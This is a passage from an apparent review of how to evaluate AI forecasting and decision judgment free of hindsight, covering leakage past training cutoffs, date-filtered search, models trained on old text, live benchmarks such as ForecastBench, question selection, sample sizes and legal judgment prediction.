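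Li and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff they put at January 2025, scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it isn't simply the better forecaster. Oddly, the paper's sorting rule puts these late-2024 questions in neither of its two sets.

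But training data with a later cutoff includes legitimate background news as well as outcomes. Asked whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from November 25, 2024 that a deal was close, and answered 45%. Using the report broke the instruction, but a forecaster at the time could fairly have used it, and it does not reveal the outcome. DeepSeek may have beaten GPT-5.1 partly because its training data included the autumn's news.

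Scores by quarter help a little in telling remembered outcomes from background knowledge. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 just after its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 just after its January 2025 cutoff. These sharp changes suggest that the models had remembered outcomes, because knowledge of outcomes ends abruptly at the cutoff while background news should go stale gradually. However, the two cutoffs are only about four months apart, so this largely repeats the late-2024 comparison.

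Li and colleagues are probably right that the instruction to forget doesn't make a model ignorant. The jumps are hard to explain otherwise, and Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. It is much less certain how much of the 0.07 comes from remembered outcomes. Li and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers became known after every model's cutoff.

### Which knowledge an instruction can suppress

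Some knowledge is easier to suppress than other knowledge. Xin Gao, Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote three sets of questions to find out which:

- 675 questions ask directly about a fact that changed, such as whether Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community.
- 303 ask for the meaning of a word that is new or has changed. Before the video app, "TikTok" suggested the sound of a clock.
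- 689 have an answer that depends on a later event which the question never mentions. A model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because only the pandemic moved them to 2021.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B followed the date limit in about 82.5% of cases for facts and 70.0% for words, but only 19.2% for the indirect questions. Judging a past decision is most like the indirect questions, because the tester wants to remove the effect of an outcome that the prompt may not mention.

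Reasoning models did far better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, against 17% for GPT-4o. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Xin Gao and colleagues offered one answer that fits the present and one that fits the past, and counted a success when the model switched to the past one. A model can do that by working out what someone in 2018 would have expected. It can even use its memory of the 2021 Games to see which answer to avoid. A forecasting question often has no obvious answer that fits the past, and the Brier score reflects small shifts in probability that a two-way choice hides.

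Better instructions help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models briefly state their date limit and then list a few relevant facts, with years, from before it. On the indirect questions, GPT-4o chose the correct answer for the period 66.4% of the time with these two steps and 50.5% without them. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 25.1%, and Asai and colleagues suspect that it leads the model to recall later events.

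These success rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Under the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the indirect questions in Xin Gao's test and 56.7% in Asai's, which kept only the questions that every model had answered correctly without a date limit. A model can also score well without applying the date limit. Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had "ever occurred", with the limit set at or before the event's date. Their method raised the success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%, but the right answer under the limit was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

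### Training a model to reject later facts

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, not just its prompt, by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used it to teach models to check dates. They argue that showing a model good answers is not enough, because the same answer can be acceptable under one date limit and forbidden under another.

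Their training examples therefore contain a question, a date limit and a proposed answer. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, writes a critique that identifies any fact nobody could have known by that date, explains the problem and marks the answer as acceptable or not. The smaller model is trained to produce this critique. At test time it answers the question without writing a critique, and the hope is that what it learned about checking carries over.

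Fine-tuning cut the leakage rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 76.75% to 0.75% on *ExAnte* questions about single events. Without the fine-tuning, the much larger GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked in 22.25% and 20.50% of cases. When the task was to write an encyclopedia-style text as of a past date, fine-tuning cut the small model's leakage only from 21.82% to 14.04%. Ding and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of 41.89 percentage points, averages these two very different results.

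To test whether the attention to dates was what reduced leakage, they replaced the critiques for the writing task with ones that checked only whether statements were true. Leakage went back up to 22.01%. Training the model to be accurate doesn't train it to leave out facts from after the cutoff date, since those facts are also true.

Ding and colleagues also found that telling the model to "use only information available before May 1, 2009" works better than telling it to "assume today is May 1, 2009", and that the limit works better before the question than after it. These findings are useful to people who can change only the prompt.

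The near-perfect score on single events shows only that the model rarely stated the real outcome, since nothing else counted as a leak. A model can pass by declining to answer or by giving any other answer. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the hidden outcome still affected the model's probabilities or judgments, and the method gives no particular reason to expect it wouldn't. If the fine-tuned model wrote a memo on the Challenger launch, it might leave out the explosion but still put the O-rings first among the risks, and every sentence would pass a fact-by-fact check.

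### Models that never saw the ending

A model trained only on text from before the decision has no knowledge of the outcome to suppress. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, built twelve such models with annual cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Training each from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text took roughly 2,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips.

The sorting uses the date when a crawler, a program that copies web pages, saved each page. The text may be much older than that date but can't be newer, so a model with a 2015 cutoff may learn from a 1995 essay, which is harmless, but not from text written after the cutoff.

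The second round of training is harder to keep free of later knowledge. Developers usually take example answers from people, who know what happened later, or from current models, which were trained on text about it. Yan and colleagues had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn documents from each period into questions and answers. A program then threw out any pair containing words that were not in the source document, apart from common function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. This keeps out new facts, but hindsight can still affect which old facts the model asks about. With 60,000 pairs a year on many subjects, the effect is probably small.

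Models that differ mainly in their cutoffs let a researcher measure leakage directly. Yan and colleagues had their models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. For each headline, they compared the 2024 model's rating with that of a model whose training stopped the year before the headline appeared. The difference between the two ratings predicted the next day's return, with a difference of one standard deviation corresponding to about 0.26 percentage points. The 2024 model may also be slightly better at interpreting text, since it averaged 41.8 on general tests against 39.4 for the 2013 model, but Yan and colleagues argue that differences in data quality are unlikely to explain the result.

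Models trained only on older text are weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects where guessing scores 25%, the DatedGPT models that answer questions score about 25% or slightly less. Most of this weakness is due to their size and training budget, since other models with one or two billion parameters do hardly better. *DatedGPT* also tests PIT, another series with 4 billion parameters, which is clearly better at everyday reasoning but no better on MMLU. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series that includes a model trained in both rounds only on text from 1999 or earlier. Its developers concede that the restriction lowers performance and offer the models as a conservative baseline for measuring leakage in others.

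That is a sensible use for them, but it doesn't solve the original problem. The tester needs the leading model without its later knowledge (the θₜ of Lopez-Lira and colleagues), and a small model with an old cutoff is a different model. If the small model judges badly, that is very little evidence about how well the large one judges.

The company PiT-Inference sells models that would fill this need if its description of them is accurate. The largest has more than 500 billion parameters and an effective cutoff of January 2020. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) had these models and three ordinary ones trade five large technology stocks in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, and compared their returns with those from holding the shares. DeepSeek 3.2 beat holding by 20.7 percentage points in 2021 but trailed it by 1.0 point in 2024. The largest PiT-Inference model beat holding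 by 6.0 points in 2021 and 7.3 points in 2024.

The pattern is consistent with one model having memorized what happened in 2021 and the other not. But five stocks and two periods are very little evidence, and a control strategy that traded at random also did 10 points worse relative to holding in 2024 than in 2021. Benhenda does not describe how the company built its models, so readers have to trust the company about the 2020 cutoff.

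Papers also disagree about DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff. Benhenda gives it as July 2024, which would make the second half of 2024 new to the model. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, which would mean the model has seen the outcomes from those months. If Benhenda is right, DeepSeek's advantage over GPT-5.1 on the late-2024 questions can't come from memorized outcomes. But DeepSeek's poor trading in 2024 can't be explained by a lack of training data from that year if Li and colleagues are right. Testers who rely on published cutoffs should check them, for instance by asking the model about events month by month.

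### Models trained on old books

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went much further back. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from digitised books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the text. They also limited the example answers in the second round of training to words from the historical source passages, much as Yan and colleagues did.

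An early version of this 1913 model still learned some later facts. Its answer to a question about the Civil Rights Act was that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a volume of the Journal of the House of Representatives. The library catalogue dates a series by its first volume, here 1789, so modern volumes passed the filter. The model had also learned of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably from a mining yearbook that began in 1882.

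Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1930, also leaks later information. It can name the American president of 1936, and in one run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933. Luo and colleagues point to Talkie's later training as a second source of leaks, because it used feedback from modern AI. That feedback introduces modern habits of language and behaviour even when it adds no facts.

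To measure leakage, researchers asked several models trained on older text about 1,744 historical events. Under their strict standard, the models recalled at most 0.1% of events from after their cutoffs. But the best version of TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of events from before its cutoff, and Talkie 34.5%. A model that can't recall most of what its training text may have covered will rarely recall later material that slipped in by accident, so the low rate for later events is weak evidence against leakage.

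The weakness comes partly from a shortage of old text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Talkie scores 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model an eighth of its size. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scores 65.9%. Some of the difference comes from the language of the questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The gap in knowledge is larger. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the version of Talkie that answers questions scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 94.4 for Kimi K3. The modern models' greater knowledge of the past includes how it turned out.

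None of these models suits the Challenger case. The training text for TypewriterLM and Talkie ends decades before anyone flew in space, and the annual series begin after the accident. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995, which covers the right era but includes the explosion and nine years of commentary on it.

### The moral opinions of the period

If someone built a capable model with a clean cutoff and asked it whether a decision was right, its answer could still come from the moral opinions in its training text, even though it could not draw on the outcome or later commentary.

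In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put twelve moral questions, adapted from long-running opinion surveys, to Talkie and GPT-5.5. One, from 1936, was whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Some of the 240 participants predicted Talkie's verdicts and reasons, and the rest predicted GPT-5.5's. Before the task, participants on average rated people of a century ago as valuing kindness and honesty more than people do today. After it, that difference disappeared among those who had predicted Talkie's answers. Several of them noticed that Talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted that principle when it judged particular groups.

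This makes a normative judgment from such a model hard to interpret. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. TypewriterLM's training text is supposed to stop at 1913, which would exclude the ruling but not earlier opinions on the question. If the model approved of the sterilisation, it might have reasoned badly from the facts, or it might be repeating what books of its time said about heredity. An objection would be more interesting because it would go against much respectable opinion, but the model could still be repeating people who had objected in print before 1913.

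The tester also has to decide which period's standards define the right answer. The Court's 1927 decision looks much better by the standards of its time than by ours, and it is unfair to fail a model for not applying our standards if it has only the older ones. This is less of a problem where values have changed little. Engineers in 1986 already agreed that a launch should not risk the crew to meet a schedule, so a model trained only on text up to January 1986 would judge the Challenger file by roughly our values.

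Models trained on older text do not fully reflect the standards of their period. Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed, because the surviving books and newspapers over-represent educated and well-connected writers. The training text can also span many decades. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, so its moral opinions may be those of 1850 as easily as those of 1913. *NoLBERT* uses the term "lookback bias" for the confusion that arises when a model mixes eras, as when "running a program" could mean organising an event or executing computer code.

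Modern values can leak in too, and Luo and colleagues point out that these are harder to detect than facts. A date check can catch an answer that mentions 1964, but if an answer treats women as men's equals, the check can't show whether that view came from a suffragist pamphlet or from the modern AI feedback in the model's second round of training.

Yakura and colleagues note that Talkie's developers also released a twin with the same design and training budget but trained on modern web text. Giving both models the same case would rule out differences in size and budget, but differences in knowledge, morals and style would remain mixed together. Yakura and colleagues also propose an experiment closer to a test of judgment. A researcher would continue training two copies of the 1930 model on text up to 1950, but remove the Second World War from one copy's text. Almost everything written in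 those years refers to the war, so that text would have to be largely invented. A single court ruling or accident affects much less of the written record. Two models trained on the same text, except that one never saw anything about the Challenger accident, would share their values and most of their ability, so the difference between their verdicts on the launch would directly measure hindsight. The filter would have to be thorough, because the lessons of the accident have spread into management books that never mention the shuttle.

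## Testing forecasts on events after the cutoff

A model cannot recall an event that has not happened yet. A tester who asks about the future can do without prompted cutoffs, which fail to make a model ignorant, and can test the best current model instead of a small one trained on old text. A live test of this kind goes as follows:

1. Fix the model, along with its instructions and any tools such as web search.
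2. Collect questions whose answers will become known later, and write down what will count as a yes.
3. Record the model's probability for each question before anyone knows the answer.
4. Wait.
5. Score the forecasts, usually with the Brier score.
6. Compare the result with the scores of people or markets, ideally on the same questions and the same day.

The comparison matters because a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are. The best expected score on fair coin tosses is 0.25, but 0.05 would be a poor score for predicting whether the presidents of stable countries will still be in office next week.

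### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from websites such as Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as whether a company's share price will be higher in 30 days. The Institute waits 50 days before ranking a new system because it found that it needs about that long to estimate performance reliably (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

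The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which the Institute introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

Always saying 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100.

In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the top AI system, made by Cassi AI (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind did not differ significantly from the superforecasters either (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model settle on a final probability. The lack of a significant difference does not prove parity, but the Institute claims only that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

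By August 11, Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on the market questions alone, with 76.6 points to their 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a statistical analysis of ForecastBench's published data.

The human score, however, comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on July 21, 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different ones. To make the two comparable, ForecastBench takes the squared error of each forecast on a market question and subtracts the squared error of the market price. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference, on its own questions, is −0.0220. Both did slightly better than the market, and the gap between them is less than 0.005. The 95% confidence intervals Dominus calculated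 are nearly the same (−0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters, −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi).

Scores from different months are not comparable either. The superforecasters' published market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the questions used to set the scale had become harder.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, raised further objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It argued that developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect and can train for them, and that the superforecasters of 2024 had many questions to answer and little time. These are fair points, though the company has an obvious interest in the matter. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

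Metaculus compares people and bots more directly by having them answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten-bot team by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By late 2026, then, the best AI systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people.

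A live test rules out recall of the outcome, but a model can still rely on other people's judgment. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw a price too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses the Institute's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the price as a forecast would score about 70.9 points. The Institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely above the score for always answering 50%.

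Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they saw. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters each did when tested alone. A model can therefore score respectably on market questions with very little judgment by relying on the crowd's opinion before an event, much as it can rely on the accepted view of the Challenger launch after the fact.

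### Replaying the past

Live tests are slow, and nobody can rerun one under the same conditions because the web keeps changing. Many researchers therefore use backtests, also called pastcasting, which ask about events that happened after the model's training cutoff but before the test. This gives them a score within hours. A model that can search the web might look up the answer, so researchers usually restrict the search engine to pages dated before the question opened.

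El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well date limits on Google searches keep out later information. They ran date-limited searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected 38,879 pages. A language model rated every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). Two people also rated 134 of the pages and agreed with the model on 76% of them.

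Only 1.2% of the pages revealed the answer, and 3.1% contained at least strong evidence of it. But there were about 100 pages per question, so 41% of the questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and 71% had at least one with strong evidence of it.

Some of these pages had changed since their official date. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023. The main text of a 2016 article on North Korea contained nothing new, but its list of related articles mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the forecasting question. Another page, marked as last updated in 2020, mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also leak information. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a model could infer that there had been none by 2024.

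To measure how much leaking pages help, El Lahib and colleagues gave 93 questions from 2025 to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that contained strong evidence or the answer. The effect on a typical backtest would be smaller, because all 93 questions had a page that gave away the answer, and the model received the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. Still, a fraction of that improvement would reverse most rankings of models.

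Saving the documents before the answer exists is safer. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did this for its 2025 pastcasting benchmark, Bench to the Future. As El Lahib and colleagues describe it, the model's queries go through today's Google, but the model receives only pages that FutureSearch had stored before the question resolved. This prevents the model from seeing later edits. The order of the results may still leak information about the outcome, as FutureSearch acknowledges, because Google ranks pages by their current relevance. If an obscure candidate went on to win an election, old articles about that candidate may come up first.

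*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces live search with an archive of 18.3 million public Reddit posts and comments, captured monthly from January 2024 to January 2026. The questions come from Polymarket, and each has its own date limit. For most questions, the limit is the archive's last day, January 31, 2026. For the rest, it is the day before betting closed. The database returns only posts from before the limit, so preventing leakage doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

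Each model forecasts once from memory alone and once after searching the archive, and the difference between the two scores measures how much the documents help. Ye and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all older than the events they forecast. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179.

The memory-only forecast also helps check whether a model has seen the outcomes. A model that did extremely well without any documents would probably have seen them. Here the memory-only scores ran from 0.214 to 0.375, so there is no sign of that.

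The documents helped most with sports and awards, and did the most harm in entertainment. Nearly all the entertainment questions were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and the answer was nearly always no. The models mostly guessed no without the archive, but with it they found fans' excitement about upcoming releases and counted it as evidence for yes.

Ye and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that their test stays ahead of new models because new markets keep resolving. Somebody also has to keep extending the archive of posts. The date limit applies only to the archive and doesn't remove what a model learned in training. A model trained on text up to the middle of 2026 therefore needs questions from after that, but the archive stops at the end of January, so the model would have to forecast from posts that were months out of date. Even in the present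 test, the median market closed 23 days after the date limit.

Live search with more safeguards is a compromise. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) filtered search results by date and used a second model to discard those containing information from after the forecast date. Murphy also cut off data tools at that date and blocked pages likely to show a question's answer. An audit with another model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. At that rate, an agent that ran ten searches with ten results each would see one or two such results per question, although many would be harmless.

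### When the training cutoff is wrong

Frozen documents don't protect a backtest if the outcome was in the model's training data, so the backtest is only as reliable as the stated training cutoff. For DeepSeek-V3.2, published cutoff dates differ by about six months. Later rounds of training can also add newer information, as they seem to have done with Talkie, and a company may update a model without changing its name.

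As a precaution, testers can leave a gap between a model's reported cutoff and the events it forecasts. Murphy used questions from October and November 2025 with models whose developers reported cutoffs of January and August 2025, but still warned that advertised dates are no guarantee. A live test avoids the problem because the tester records the forecast before the outcome exists.

A small amount of contamination can matter. Suppose a model scores 0.22 on questions it has never seen and 0.02 on those whose answers it has memorized. If one question in ten was in its training data, its average is

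0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.20

That looks like an improvement in forecasting, and in a test of 100 questions it takes only ten remembered answers.

### Questions that give away their own answers

In November 2021 Metaculus opened a question on whether another country would join NATO before 2024. It resolved yes in April 2023, when Finland joined. If a tester had built a backtest in the summer of 2023 from all the questions that had resolved by then, it could have included this question only because the answer was yes, since the question could not have resolved no until January 2024. A model could therefore answer correctly from the date the test was built, without any information about NATO.

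Paleka, Goel and colleagues warned about leaks of this kind in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Evaluators can prevent them by choosing questions by deadline and leaving out any whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known.

Wording is harder to fix, because people who write questions after the event tend to ask about whatever turned out to matter. In January 1986, hardly anyone outside the booster project would have thought to ask "Will an O-ring fail on the next shuttle flight?", and the question points to the cause of the Challenger disaster. Questions written at the time, such as those on Metaculus, are much less likely to hint at the outcome.

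Hindcast has a less visible selection effect. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit had discussed, so they had a model rate how strongly the archive supported the outcome that occurred, and kept only markets with the top rating. This probably removed many cases in which the posts supported the wrong outcome. The archive therefore looks more helpful than it would be for a forecaster who doesn't know which discussions to trust. The clean web pages in the Google study gave almost no benefit, and nobody had selected those questions for having helpful evidence. The two studies also used different models and documents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

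They also balanced the answers. In the original pool, 83% of markets resolved to no, but the final set has 106 yeses and 110 noes. Balancing stops a model from scoring well by always answering no, but it also penalises a forecaster who has correctly learned that most such markets resolve to no.

### How many questions a test needs

A question stops being a clean test once models are trained on data that includes its answer. Li and colleagues had 276 questions whose answers came after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models. GPT-5.4, with a reported cutoff of August 2025, may have been trained on many of those answers. Murphy's questions from late 2025 will become useless in the same way. Testers can write new questions, but then they have to wait for the answers, and by that time the developer may have replaced the model. This pushes testers towards questions that resolve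 within weeks, which leaves out most of the consequences by which people judge big decisions.

Good forecasters are hard to tell apart when there are too few questions. Suppose two models have true average Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.22. That gap is worth detecting, because *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that when the best models trailed superforecasters by 0.017, the difference represented about a year of progress.

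Assume that each model's scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, a plausible spread for scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both models answer the same questions, their scores will tend to be good or bad together, because some questions are harder than others. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty, so take 0.62 as the correlation between the two models' scores. The difference between their scores on a single question then has a standard deviation of

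s = 0.25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.62)) ≈ 0.218

For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

n = (2.8 × s / 0.02)² ≈ 930 questions

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

The chance of detecting the gap is about 15% with 100 questions and about 27% with Hindcast's 216. If the models answer different questions, the correlation drops to zero and each model must answer about 2,450 questions.

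Even these figures are too low for most real tests, because they treat the questions as independent. Ten questions about the same election provide much less information than ten independent ones. Easy questions also add little, and Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

### Predicting a decision and judging it

A live test is the cleanest way to test a model's predictions. Good results on several hundred fresh questions are strong evidence that a model can work from incomplete information without overconfidence, provided that it did more than repeat the market price. Anyone who judges decisions needs that ability. But a live test still scores predictions against what happened, so it measures only the forecasting part of judging decisions.

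This limitation is clearest when the event is itself a decision. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market. If the Federal Reserve is about to leave interest rates too low, the best forecast is that it will do so, and a model that makes this forecast gets the same score whether it thinks the policy is wise, foolish or not worth considering.

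Forecasts of what would follow from each option are more useful to someone making a choice, but they are less proven. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions (if this happens, how likely is that?) than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought models still trailed top superforecasters.

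A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead the person making the decision. In Alexander's example, a weak economy may be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because voters turn against governments when the economy is already weak. That doesn't mean electing the opposition would harm the economy. To advise on a decision, a model has to estimate what the decision would cause.

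Such estimates are hard to check, because only one of the options is ever carried out. If NASA had waited for warmer weather in January 1986, nobody would have found out whether the joint would have failed in the cold. The Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but hopes the game will at least show how much less accurate models are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

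Even perfect causal forecasts would not settle what to do. Suppose a model could establish that a cold launch had a 3% chance of killing the crew and that waiting a week would reduce this to 2%. Whether to wait would still depend on how much risk to the crew is acceptable to keep a schedule, and whether the crew have agreed to that risk.

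## Testing verdicts without giving away the ruling

Court rulings are convenient for testing verdicts because every case comes with a written record and an official answer. But the model may have seen that answer in training, which a tester can prevent by choosing rulings from after the training cutoff. The description of the case may also give the result away, because the court wrote it after deciding. This can happen with recent rulings too, and it can raise the score of even a simple program that has no other source of information.

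### Facts written after the decision

Many researchers have taken the facts from published judgments and asked a program to predict the result. But judges select and phrase the facts to support a decision they have already made. A judge who has ruled against a worker may write that the worker "failed to establish" an allegation, when before the hearing one could say only that the worker had made it. The papers the parties file beforehand would give away less about the ruling, but researchers can rarely get them.

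In 2023 Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting judgments and argued that relatively few of them predicted future judgments. In 2021 Medvedeva and other colleagues had trained a program on European Court of Human Rights documents written before the judgment, and its performance dropped. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out that such a drop can occur because the earlier documents don't give away the ruling or because they lack facts that the court later relied on.

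Watson and colleagues measured how often case summaries gave away the outcome in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, since one judgment often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and age discrimination. A program was given a few words naming each claim and a short summary of the facts, and had to predict a win, a loss or some other result, such as an order for more evidence. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments and was prompted to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two expert readers saw signs of it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

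One of the best programs was also one of the simplest. It gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases and adds them up. DeepSeek-V3.1 marked 200 of these phrases (4%) as likely to reveal the result, and Watson and colleagues tested the program with and without them. For each of the three results, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the program's predictions of that result that are right, and recall is the share of the true instances that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the three results, so a program can't score well by always predicting the most common one.

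| What the predictor had | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| All phrases in training, marked ones removed from the test | 60.85 |
| Marked phrases removed from training | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 marked phrases | 56.07 |
| Two human experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

A program that looked only for phrases such as "claimant failed to" beat two doctoral students who specialised in employment law. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, who saw the same phrases but had not trained on 32,030 labelled claims. Still, it shows that a program can beat lawyers on this test without any legal reasoning.

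Removing the marked phrases lowered the program's score by less than two points, and Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leaks. That is more optimistic than the result justifies, because the same hint may remain in other words, and deleting phrases can't restore the facts that the judge left out.

Identifying which phrases leak the ruling is also hard. When a law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked 30 of them, they agreed on 73%, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor on only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is most of the name of a common type of claim, and the type of claim is known before the hearing. Some of the 56 points may therefore come from legitimate information.

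Recall seems to have mattered little here. Asked to predict the results directly, DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. (The paper says that every model beat the human experts, which can't be true of the 47.) A model that remembered these judgments would have done far better. With obscure tribunal cases, the wording of the summary is a bigger danger than recall, but with famous cases a tester has to guard against both. For example, taking the facts of the Challenger launch from the Commission's report would draw a model's attention to the O-rings before it had weighed anything.

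### The Supreme Court's 2024 term

The US Supreme Court publishes material before it rules, including the parties' written arguments (briefs) and hearing transcripts, so a tester does not need the Court's own account of the facts. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) used this material to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether each justice would vote to reverse or affirm the lower court. The training cases came from the terms that began in 2010 through 2023, and the test cases came from the term that began in October 2024. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's original training, so the model had not read the rulings it was predicting.

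The same may not be true of the models that prepared its input. Stiglitz used leading language models that the paper doesn't name to turn the briefs and transcripts into a structured description of each case, including what was at stake in adopting one rule over another. If those models came out after the rulings, their training data may have included the results, which may have influenced how they described the stakes, much as a ruling influences a judge's description. Stiglitz is also publishing live predictions for the following term, which would remove this doubt as long as the descriptions are finished before the Court rules.

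The model predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases correctly. Players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction league, together predicted about 80% of votes and 76% of cases correctly. The players could follow the news until just before each ruling, while the model had to make its predictions at the end of the hearing, so its result is better than the comparison suggests.

Someone who had answered "reverse" every time would have got 41 of the 56 cases right, or 73%. The Court chooses most of its own cases, and it tends to choose those in which the justices suspect that the lower court went wrong. The model got 46 right. It differed from the constant answer only in the nine cases where it predicted "affirm", and it was right in seven of them. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time, so the model's lead could be luck.

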